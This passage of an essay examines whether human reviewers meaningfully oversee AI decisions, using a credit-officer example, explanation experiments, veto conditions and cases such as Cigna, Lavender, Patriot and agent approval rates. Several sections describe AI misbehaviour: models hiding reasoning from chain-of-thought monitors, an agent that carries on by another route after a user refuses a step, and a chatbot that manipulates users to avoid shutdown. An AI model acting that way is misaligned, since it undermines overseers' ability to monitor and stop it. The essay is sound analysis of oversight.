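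The correct prediction is a refusal, because €1,100 is 42% of €2,600. One such question proves little, since a guess has a good chance of being right. If the software grants 80% of applications, an officer who always predicts a grant will be right 80% of the time. An evaluator should therefore use equal numbers of grants and refusals. With 20 cases split this way, an officer who guesses at random will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

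The correct answer to the reversal question is that the nurse's housing costs would have to fall by €540, from €1,580 to €1,040. The evaluator can check this by entering the lower figure and seeing whether the software then proposes a grant. An officer who answers correctly understands how the proposal depends on housing costs, but she may still believe that the nurse pays two rents.

Asking an officer to explain the decision is closer to what the applicant cares about, but the officer can pass by repeating what is on the screen. A follow-up question such as "Which flats are these two rents for?" makes that harder, because she would have to go back to the bank statements, where she would find the mistake.

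The pausing method comes from aviation research. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people keep track of complex situations, developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in the 1980s. The experimenter freezes a flight simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the pilot what is present (where is the other aircraft?), what it means (is it a threat?) and what will happen next (where will it be in a minute?).

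A lender could do the same by blanking an officer's screen 40 seconds into a file. If she cannot say what the applicant earns or wants to borrow, she is probably not reading. But SAGAT also tests memory, so an officer who looks up each figure when she needs it may do badly despite reviewing the file well. Officers may also read more carefully on days when they expect questions, just as they may when they expect planted errors.

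Officer C could pass all four tests. The tests can show that a reviewer doesn't understand enough to catch an error, but not that she applies what she understands.

### Experiments on explanations

Developers often try to improve comprehension by having the software explain its proposals. An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors if it makes her more likely to accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. An influential early experiment found that explanations can make reviewers more likely to accept proposals whether they are right or wrong.

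In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave online workers three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right, roughly the same as people working alone. Each condition had about 100 participants. Those who judged reviews earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they couldn't earn it by copying the AI.

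Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that counted most towards the answer for the reviews and was a short argument written by a person for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence, they reached 89%, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. With an explanation as well, they reached 88%. The difference between seeing and not seeing an explanation was not significant in any of the three tasks.

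That average combines two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, these explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, but improved their performance on the book reviews by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

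Better explanations did not solve the problem. Highlights chosen by a human expert produced no significant improvement over the machine's. The researchers also showed people arguments for the two most likely answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. They may have become suspicious without being able to work out the right answer.

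An explanation of this kind is an argument for the proposal, and it may be just as convincing when the proposal is wrong. For example, "Housing costs 61% of income" would be an excellent reason to refuse someone who really paid two rents, but not someone who paid one and was mistakenly recorded as paying two.

Language models can now write such arguments in fluent prose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

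The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but the effect weakened with the extremely persuasive version, which they may have found unconvincing. Acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. The researchers did not plan that comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracy result, but it agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found with older technology.

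Marusich and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Martens and others that measured understanding directly. Most users found written narratives more convincing than numerical explanations, and the narratives tended to greatly improve their understanding of the model's reasoning, but this did not affect whether they agreed with the AI's decisions. Better comprehension of the software may therefore leave a reviewer's decisions largely unchanged.

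Other experiments do show a benefit. The closest to the credit officer's job is *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), in which 288 people were asked to accept or reject eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI's proposal alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. Explanations that listed the application's most important features did not improve accuracy. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the application that would reverse the proposal, did improve it, although participants found them less understandable. People also relied on the AI more when it reported high confidence, so a lender should check that high confidence goes with fewer errors.

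This is another reason not to measure comprehension by asking people how well they understood. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar mismatch. Their participants preferred the expert's highlights but did no better with them.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to recognise deceptive texts with an AI's help. All three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), the effect of explanations depended on how accurate people thought the AI was. Among people who thought its accuracy was low, those who saw counterfactual explanations improved their average score from 2.39 to 2.84. Among people who thought its accuracy was high, counterfactual explanations were associated with the most agreement with the AI, even when its predictions were wrong, and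 some people did worse as a result.

Feedback may explain part of this variation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI to the better of the two working alone. Only ten of these studies had some participants who learned the correct answers as they went along.

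When people got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). When people got both explanations and feedback, they and the AI did 0.3 better, but that interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The estimated gap between the two groups is 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Berger and colleagues think feedback lets people learn when to trust the AI's explanations.

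None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies with feedback might be responsible. Feedback is also not enough by itself, since participants in Bansal's and Marusich's experiments received it after every answer and explanations still did not make them more accurate.

An explanation's value probably also depends on what it lets the reviewer check. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides attempts to reduce overreliance into those that help people weigh the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI. In the nurse's case, an explanation of the second type might be that the software gave great weight to her housing costs. Showing the officer the two rent payments with their dates and addresses would be more useful, because she could see within seconds that one had stopped.

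Explanations of how a system works in general can also reveal errors. Bansal and colleagues mention a medical model whose explanations helped experts notice that it treated a history of asthma as *lowering* the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors could see that this was absurd without studying any particular patient. Similarly, a lender might give an experienced officer a list of the software's main rules to read once, with plenty of time, before she reviews any files.

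### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

The examples so far have assumed that the software really proposed to refuse the nurse because of her housing costs. An explanation is called faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output, and many explanations may not be faithful.

Bansal and colleagues chose the highlighted words with LIME, a common method. LIME makes many small changes to a text, records how the AI's output changes, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The highlights describe the simpler model, which may differ from the AI in important ways.

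A language model's explanation is just more text that the model generates. Marusich and colleagues obtained the three styles of explanation by changing the last instruction to the model. The predictions stayed the same for 56 of 58 people in the income data and 55 of 58 students. The tone of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the evidence supports the prediction.

Suppose the lender's software proposes refusals because of the applicant's district but displays a sentence about housing costs. An officer might then pass the explaining-back test by giving a reason that played no part in the proposal. How much this matters depends on what she is supposed to understand. If an applicant's housing costs are 45% of income, the officer can confirm this from the bank statements and refuse the loan for a good reason under the lender's rules, whatever led the software to propose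 refusal.

But she could miss that the software approves applicants from other districts who have the same housing costs. Each refusal would look correct on its own, and only comparing many files would reveal the discrimination. An auditor could test the stated reason by lowering the housing costs in a copy of the file. If the software still proposes a refusal, housing costs cannot be the whole explanation. The auditor could then change only the district.

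Many recent language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This text seems a better guide to the model's reasoning than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use it to reach the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that reading these steps is a promising way to detect misbehaviour, but that it misses some cases and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

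The evidence has become less encouraging since then. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring, because a model that cannot control this text will find it hard to hide anything in it. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

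The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, came to a similar conclusion in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

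Recent models can solve harder problems without writing down any steps, and they are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, notes that AISI tested such omissions only with explicit instructions. The report gives no figures for how often they occur in ordinary use.

This research implies that a reviewer should treat the model's written reasoning as a list of claims to check against the file. If she has read only the reasoning, she may understand neither the case nor the proposal. The research is mostly about AI agents that might do something harmful, not about loan proposals, and it does not show that written reasoning is usually false.

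### The case against requiring comprehension

People constantly rely on things they don't understand, usually with good reason. A doctor trusts a thermometer without knowing how its sensor works. A credit officer relies on a surveyor's valuation of a house, although she couldn't have produced or checked it herself. If she controls the mortgage decision when she relies on the surveyor, it seems arbitrary to say she loses control when she relies on equally good software.

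*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines a strong version of this argument, called AI preemptionism, which holds that a person who recognises an AI as a reliable authority should replace their own reasons with its output instead of weighing the two together. The main support for this view is the AI's track record. The same reasoning applied to the 100 disputed files, where an officer who couldn't recognise the software's errors did best to follow it every time. Comprehension might even do harm if it makes her confident enough to overrule software that is more accurate than she is.

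Another objection is that comprehension doesn't guarantee control. A lender could spend heavily on training and clear explanations and end up with more people like C, especially if explanations make proposals more convincing.

This second objection is correct, but it shows only that comprehension is not sufficient. Comprehension may still be necessary, since officer B, who lacks it, does more harm than good with his power to reject.

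The argument from instruments and experts is harder to answer. Lange accepts that deferring to an AI can be rational but rejects preemptionism, partly because an AI's errors are harder to notice than a person's. A human expert may hesitate, contradict herself or admit that a question is outside her field, whereas software may produce a wrong answer in the same form as a right one. A good track record can also make people assume that the AI has taken everything into account. And if a doctor stops thinking about a diagnosis because the AI has given one, she has no reasons of her own to help her notice a mistake.

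Lange's alternative is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations. In the lender's case, they might look like this:

- The case is outside the area in which someone has validated the AI. The lender tested its software on salaried applicants, and this one is a self-employed musician.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors. Last month's audit found that the software often counts two rents for people who have just moved.
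- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees. A senior underwriter has looked at the same file and would grant the loan.
- The reviewer has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider. The nurse has phoned to say that her old lease ended in March.

Lange also sets minimum requirements for the system. It must have shown sustained accuracy in its field, its reliability must be checked continually, and users must have a way to detect the four situations. He thought few AI systems met these conditions, though some narrow medical imaging tools came close. Models have improved considerably since, which makes the accuracy requirement easier to meet. But their reliability must still be checked continually, and an officer with 72 seconds per file may have no way to detect the four situations.

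The thermometer comparison supports Lange's position, because we rely on thermometers under similar conditions. The manufacturer has tested them, and a nurse who reads 31°C on a patient who is sitting up and talking will take the temperature again. She doesn't understand the sensor, but she knows which readings are plausible and can see the patient's condition.

Lange therefore drops the demand that reviewers understand why the software made each proposal, but still requires them to understand the case and the software in general. The officer has to know what the validated area is and read enough of the file to recognise an applicant outside it. To judge whether the software has considered the end of the lease, she needs a rough idea of what information it uses.

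People may find exceptions too easily. In a classic example from the 1950s by the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. Overruling the formula is obviously right in that case, but a reviewer may treat weak evidence as if it were a broken leg, much as Douer and Meyer's students gave too much weight to their own judgement. A lender could reduce this problem by requiring officers to name the exception and the evidence for it, and by checking later how often they were right.

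Lange also warns that experts who always defer may lose the skill they need to notice exceptions. He thinks his approach reduces this risk because it keeps them looking for reasons not to defer. That seems plausible if exceptions are fairly common, but an officer who finds one in every 5,000 files will probably stop looking.

Even when an officer is justified in deferring to the software, the nurse doesn't get a proper answer. "The software is right about 99% of files like yours" could give the officer good reason to believe that a refusal is correct, but the nurse still doesn't learn what about her finances led to it or what she could dispute. An officer who defers in this way has decided, perhaps with good reason, to rely on the software, but it is much less clear that she has decided anything about the nurse.

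## Veto definitions: whether the reviewer could have stopped the decision

An officer who normally defers to the software will sometimes want to stop it, for example if the nurse phones about her old lease and the officer concludes that the refusal is wrong. Under the veto test, the officer controls the decision only if she can then prevent it. The "reject" button on her screen is weak evidence that she can, because officer A has one too.

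### Seven conditions for a usable veto

A rejection can fail at several points between the proposal and the applicant. The table lists the conditions in a convenient order for checking.

| Condition | Question about the credit officer | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Do the lender's rules let her reject this proposal? | Only her manager may overturn a refusal |
| Notice | Does she learn of the proposal before it takes effect? | The alert arrives after the letter has gone out |
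| Time | Can she check the file before the deadline? | She has one minute for a six-minute check |
| Information | Can she see what she needs to find an error? | The screen shows housing costs but no rent payments |
| Means | Does she have a control that works? | The "reject" button produces an error message |
| Tolerable cost | Can she say no without serious harm to herself? | Each rejection reduces her bonus |
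| Lasting effect | Does the outcome stay stopped? | The software sends the same refusal the next day |

Checking in this order saves work, because one clear failure shows that the veto was unusable. Reading the lender's rules takes an hour, while tracing rejections through its computer systems may take days. The deactivation clause in the Geneva weapons text covers only means and time.

The means of veto must suit the decision. Stopping a weapon from firing keeps the target safe for the moment, but if the officer only blocks the refusal, the nurse still has no loan. A usable veto over a refusal therefore includes a way to grant the loan or pass the file to someone who can.

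The last condition is easy to overlook with AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studied how software practitioners grant permissions to agents. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent switched to another approach and carried on, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. Users often want an agent to try another approach, for example to finish without reading a confidential file. But if the user objected to the whole plan, refusing one step achieves very little. The lender would have a similar problem if its software dropped the housing costs and proposed refusing the nurse because she had changed address.

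### The time budget

An hour of breaks cuts the officer's day to seven hours, which leaves 63 seconds instead of 72 for each of the 400 decisions. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can check at most 70 files.

Even that figure holds only if the other 330 files take no time. If she spends five seconds approving each file she doesn't check, she can properly check only 65. If she picks these at random, she will see about three of the day's 20 wrong proposals, so she would catch about 16% of them even if she never missed an error in a file she checked. Checking all 400 files would take 40 hours a day, which would require six officers.

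The lender might reply, sometimes correctly, that averages are misleading because most files are easy. If 360 files need 30 seconds each and 40 need six minutes each, the work fits exactly into seven hours. But the officer has to recognise the difficult files within 30 seconds, and the nurse's file looked easy, with housing costs of 61% against a limit of 40%. An evaluator should therefore measure how long officers take to find known errors, including errors in files that look simple.

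A time budget can prove that a reviewer did not check every case properly, but not that she did, since an officer with six minutes per file might spend five of them on something else.

### Could have stopped it, and would have

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

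- Causal power: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: they can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests.

Authority, means and lasting effect all belong to causal power. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or taking an action that the workplace ignores by default. Officer A's "reject" button is a pseudo-option. Notice and information belong to epistemic access. Time affects both causal power and epistemic access, because a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and an override available for a split second may be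 impossible to press.

It is less clear whether a reviewer has a veto when using it would have serious personal consequences. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a production line for no reason. On that view, an officer who would lose her bonus for rejecting a proposal can still reject it. They discuss the burden of overriding mainly as a threat to intentions, since people who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding when they lack a good explanation. For a veto test, it seems better to treat severe personal consequences as a failure of the veto itself, since few people would say that an officer could realistically have rejected a proposal if she would have lost her job for it.

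Smaller burdens also add up. If every rejection requires a six-minute form, officer D loses two of her seven hours on a day with 20 wrong proposals, while C loses no time. The lender has a legitimate reason to want explanations, but it could also ask for them on a random sample of approvals.

The two lists differ mainly in that the seven conditions concern only what the reviewer could do. Given enough time, Officer C meets all seven, but he fails Sterz and colleagues' requirement of fitting intentions because he would approve anything. They also require self-control, which a reviewer may lose through exhaustion or because the job is too dull for anyone to stay attentive. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore recommends making the work stimulating and giving overseers autonomy. It also suggests that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, although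 designers cannot prevent bad ones.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible and the fourth makes them effective as well. This is plausible for C, who is responsible for the errors he lets through but useless as a safeguard. It is less convincing for A. She lacks causal power, so on this account she apparently bears no responsibility for an unfair refusal that she approved because she agreed with it, though Frankfurt would hold her responsible.

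Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight, and this makes their account useful in many settings. Someone judging a single decision will probably find the seven narrower conditions easier to apply, since most of them can be checked with a document, a log or a trial run.

### Insurance claims, air strikes and missiles

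In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of America's largest health insurers, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month, which would have taken her 6,000 hours at six minutes per claim.

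The doctors presumably had the authority to approve payment, but if the report is right, they lacked the time and information to know when they should. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the congressional committee that oversees health insurance, wrote to Cigna that the process might leave policyholders paying for care their contracts covered, according to ProPublica. Members of Cigna's health plans also sued, arguing that state rules required a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, The Hospitalist reported.

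Cigna said that press reports had mischaracterised the system. It said it used the technology to verify the coding of common, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, and that the review denied nobody care because it came after treatment. Patients still got the bill when a claim was denied. Cigna's reply is partly persuasive, because comparing two codes may take only a second. But it is a better defence of the software's accuracy than of the doctor's role, because if the comparison settled the matter, the doctor's signature added no medical judgement.

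In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 made a similar allegation about air strikes. It quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said a system called Lavender had marked thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

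The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives. This conflicts with the officers' account of what the software did. Both accounts of the review could be accurate, since the military described its rules and the officers described their practice. Logs of how long analysts spent on each target and what they opened would help settle the question, but the military has not published any. If the 20-second figure is right, the officers had the authority and a working way to reject a target, but hardly enough time to find the errors they expected.

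The Patriot incidents of 2003 show that a somewhat longer veto period may not help. Patriot is an American air-defence system that classifies objects on its radar and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting it.

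Britain's Ministry of Defence inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and that the equipment that should have identified it as friendly did not work. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had a poor picture of the airspace because their communications equipment had not yet arrived. They did have the authority, notice and means to hold fire. The inquiry found that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

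The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also credited Patriot with engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Hesitating more can't be the whole solution, because a crew that waits too long may let a real missile through. In the Tornado case, better information seems to have mattered more than a few extra seconds.

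### How often people approve AI agents' requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests. In auto mode, software checks the commands instead.

Anthropic says most of these requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so a test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software vendor that summarised Anthropic's results, reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

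These catch rates do not measure how often the people or the software blocked harmless commands. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent runs with fewer interruptions. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if people tire of approving.

Poor information is another cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request included too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

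Letting people write their own rules does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants decided beforehand which kinds of action the agent could always take, never take or take only after asking. This arrangement blocked fewer unwanted actions than case-by-case approval. The agent carried out 148 unwanted actions under it, and users had approved 133 of them after choosing to be asked about that kind of action.

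### Approval beforehand, review afterwards and sampling

A lender that cannot fit 400 proper checks into a day could review some decisions later or check only a sample. A pilot in Utah uses each arrangement in turn. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages.

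| Stage | Physician's review | What the physician can stop |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | The prescription |
| Second stage, 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | Further use of the treatment |
| Third stage | Reviews a sample each week | Further use by patients in the sample |

Only the first stage gives the physician a veto over the prescription itself. In the second, a patient may already have applied the cream before the physician objects. Such a late objection is probably acceptable for a mild skin treatment, whose effects a doctor can usually reverse, but it would not be acceptable for surgery or an air strike. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation when an agent's action would be hard to undo.

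Sampling mainly protects future patients. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, 20 of them wrong, and a physician checks 50 at random. On average she will see one of the wrong ones, and her review does not protect the other 19 patients. But if an update raises the error rate from 2% to 10%, a sample of the same size will contain about five errors, and she can ask the company to suspend the system. This veto over the system works only if she has the authority to use it.

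The first stage also provides limited evidence, because even if a perfectly careful physician found no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but high agreement is hard to interpret for the same reasons as in C and D.

The pilot has safeguards besides physicians. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it cannot prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and prohibits its terms of service from excluding liability for harm. Patients can therefore hold the company responsible even when no physician could have stopped their prescription.

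An earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has already led to a dispute about such stages. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Officials refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the pilot was operating safely because a physician still reviewed every renewal.

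That argument depends on whether the physicians have a usable veto. The letter says that reviewers analyse each disagreement between physician and AI and score its risk, which is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't say how long physicians spend on a renewal. Officials also invited the board to examine how often the physicians and the AI agree. If physicians approve without checking, agreement will be high, and the state may treat that agreement as evidence that it can safely reduce the physicians' role.

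The American consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". But continuous review can be worse if it leaves each physician only seconds per case. Starting with full review and relaxing it later seems reasonable if the state first measures how many errors the physicians catch.

### An obedient system and an inattentive overseer

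Computer scientists have studied a related power, the ability to shut an AI system down. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The chatbot could defeat the user's control by manipulating the user into staying, or by opening a new window after the user has told it to stop.

In their notation, H = 0 means that the person requests shutdown, S = 0 means that the system shuts down, and U is the benefit to the person, with zero as a neutral level. They set three requirements:

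- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system always shuts down on request. The "do" means that this must hold even in situations where the person would not normally make the request.
- Vigilance: if E[U | information] < E[U with S = 0 | information], then H = 0. The person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing is worse on average than stopping.
- Caution: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does not leave the person worse off than the neutral level on average.

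Carey and Everitt prove that a system benefits the person, in the sense that E[U] ≥ 0, if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks for shutdown and the obedient system complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Expected utility is therefore at least as high as it would be if the system always stopped, and that is at least zero because the system is cautious.

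The lender's case shows that a system can do more harm than good even when the software carries out every rejection. Suppose each right decision counts as +1, each wrong one as −30, and each stopped one as 0. The day's total is 380 − 600 = −220 with C as the reviewer and +380 with D. A reviewer who rejects nothing by mistake has to catch at least eight of the 20 errors for the system to do more good than harm.

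An officer who rejected all 400 proposals would count as vigilant, because vigilance permits unnecessary requests to stop. Her result would be zero, with no harm done but no benefit either. Carey and Everitt note that better information helps a person stay vigilant with fewer requests.

Vigilance is also weaker than error sensitivity, because it depends on what the person can see. An officer whose screen shows only "housing costs 61%" may still be vigilant when she approves the nurse's refusal, since such refusals are usually right. Carey and Everitt's guarantee concerns the average result, so the decision about the nurse can still be wrong.

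Caution closes a different loophole, in which a system avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the lender dismissed everyone who could assess a loan by hand, stopping the software would leave every applicant waiting. An officer who found serious errors might then reasonably let it run, even though her stop button still worked, because using it would harm the people she was supposed to protect.

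Carey and Everitt contrast such a system with one that works out what people want and stops when it should, whatever they tell it. The second system may produce good results, but it might not follow the person's wishes if they changed. This is a reasonable way to distinguish good outcomes from control. Their own standard is very demanding, though, because it requires the person to be vigilant with certainty, and defining vigilance and caution exactly requires knowing what is good for the person. An officer with 63 seconds per file can at best approximate that standard.

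### A veto nobody uses

Suppose an officer has rejected none of the software's recommendations for a year. She may trust the software for good reasons, or she may have learned that rejecting is useless. Her record looks the same in both cases, so one could object that an unused veto is no evidence of control.

The objection is right about the record, but the lender can test most of the seven conditions without waiting for a real disagreement. It could run a drill in which she overrides the refusal in a test file and someone follows the file to see whether the refusal still goes out. That would expose officer A's problem within a day or two. Planted errors can then help show whether an officer accepts the system's recommendations out of justified trust or out of habit.

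Comparing different kinds of request can also help show whether a reviewer could have refused. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Evidently they know how to refuse and find doing so tolerable, so helplessness is a poor explanation for why they let the other 97% of individual requests through. Habit and the harmlessness of most commands are more likely explanations. The interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* also point to fatigue and pressure to deliver.

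Reviewers' own reports are worth collecting too. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants with a meaningful choice. Credit officers who say their approvals make no difference may just be modest, but it would be sensible to check what happens to their rejections.

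### Who chooses the options

A reviewer with a perfect veto can still approve something she dislikes. In 1978, the political scientists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described how this happens, using a model in which officials propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If rejection leads to something the voters like even less, the officials can win approval for a much larger budget than the voters want.

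Suppose the officer thinks an applicant should borrow €9,000, and considers a loan worse the further it is from that amount. If she rejects a proposal, the applicant gets nothing, which is €9,000 away from her ideal. The software proposes €17,000, only €8,000 away, so she approves. She has understood the file and could have stopped the loan, but the applicant borrows nearly twice what she thinks is right. If a rejection led to a standard loan of €6,000 instead of no loan, she would reject anything above €12,000.

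Carey and Everitt's guarantee allows this, because it means only that the result will be no worse on average than shutting the system down. They give the example of a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because the benefit of the cure outweighs the harm of the manipulation.

Whoever selects the files for review has a similar power. If the officer can check only 70 of 400 files and the software chooses which, she can't veto the decisions on the other 330. Sterz and colleagues think preselection may help because it leaves the reviewer more time for doubtful cases. It helps only if the selection is good, so she should also check some files at random.

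Limiting a person's options can improve their decisions. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which software offers a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. For certain tasks, people who had to choose from this set made the right decision more often. But the researchers had designed the set to include the right answer, whereas a lender may design its menu to sell larger loans.

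A veto therefore protects the reviewer only from outcomes she considers worse than the result of rejecting. To control which loan the applicant gets, she must also be able to enter an amount herself or ask for a different proposal. With that power, the officer in the example would grant €9,000.

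## How data-protection and AI law tell real involvement from a formality

A loan officer who can set the loan amount herself has more control than one who can only click "reject", but the law may count both as human involvement. This matters to the lender because Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

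The lender may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards for her. If it relies on a contract or consent, these must at least let her get a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

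These rules apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the lender shows that an officer took part, it needs no exception, and Article 22 gives the applicant none of these safeguards. The nurse whose old rent the software counted twice may therefore be worse off with an inattentive officer than with none, because without the officer she could have insisted that somebody look at her rent payments.

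### The European guidelines

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, quotes the central rule from the European data protection authorities' joint guidelines on Article 22: a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result.

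Authority corresponds to the veto test and competence mostly to the comprehension test. "Actual influence" is harder to place. Like the British regulator's "actual impact", it is fairest to officer D if it means outcome dependence. But officer C also passes under that reading, although he is probably the kind of reviewer the authorities meant to exclude.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

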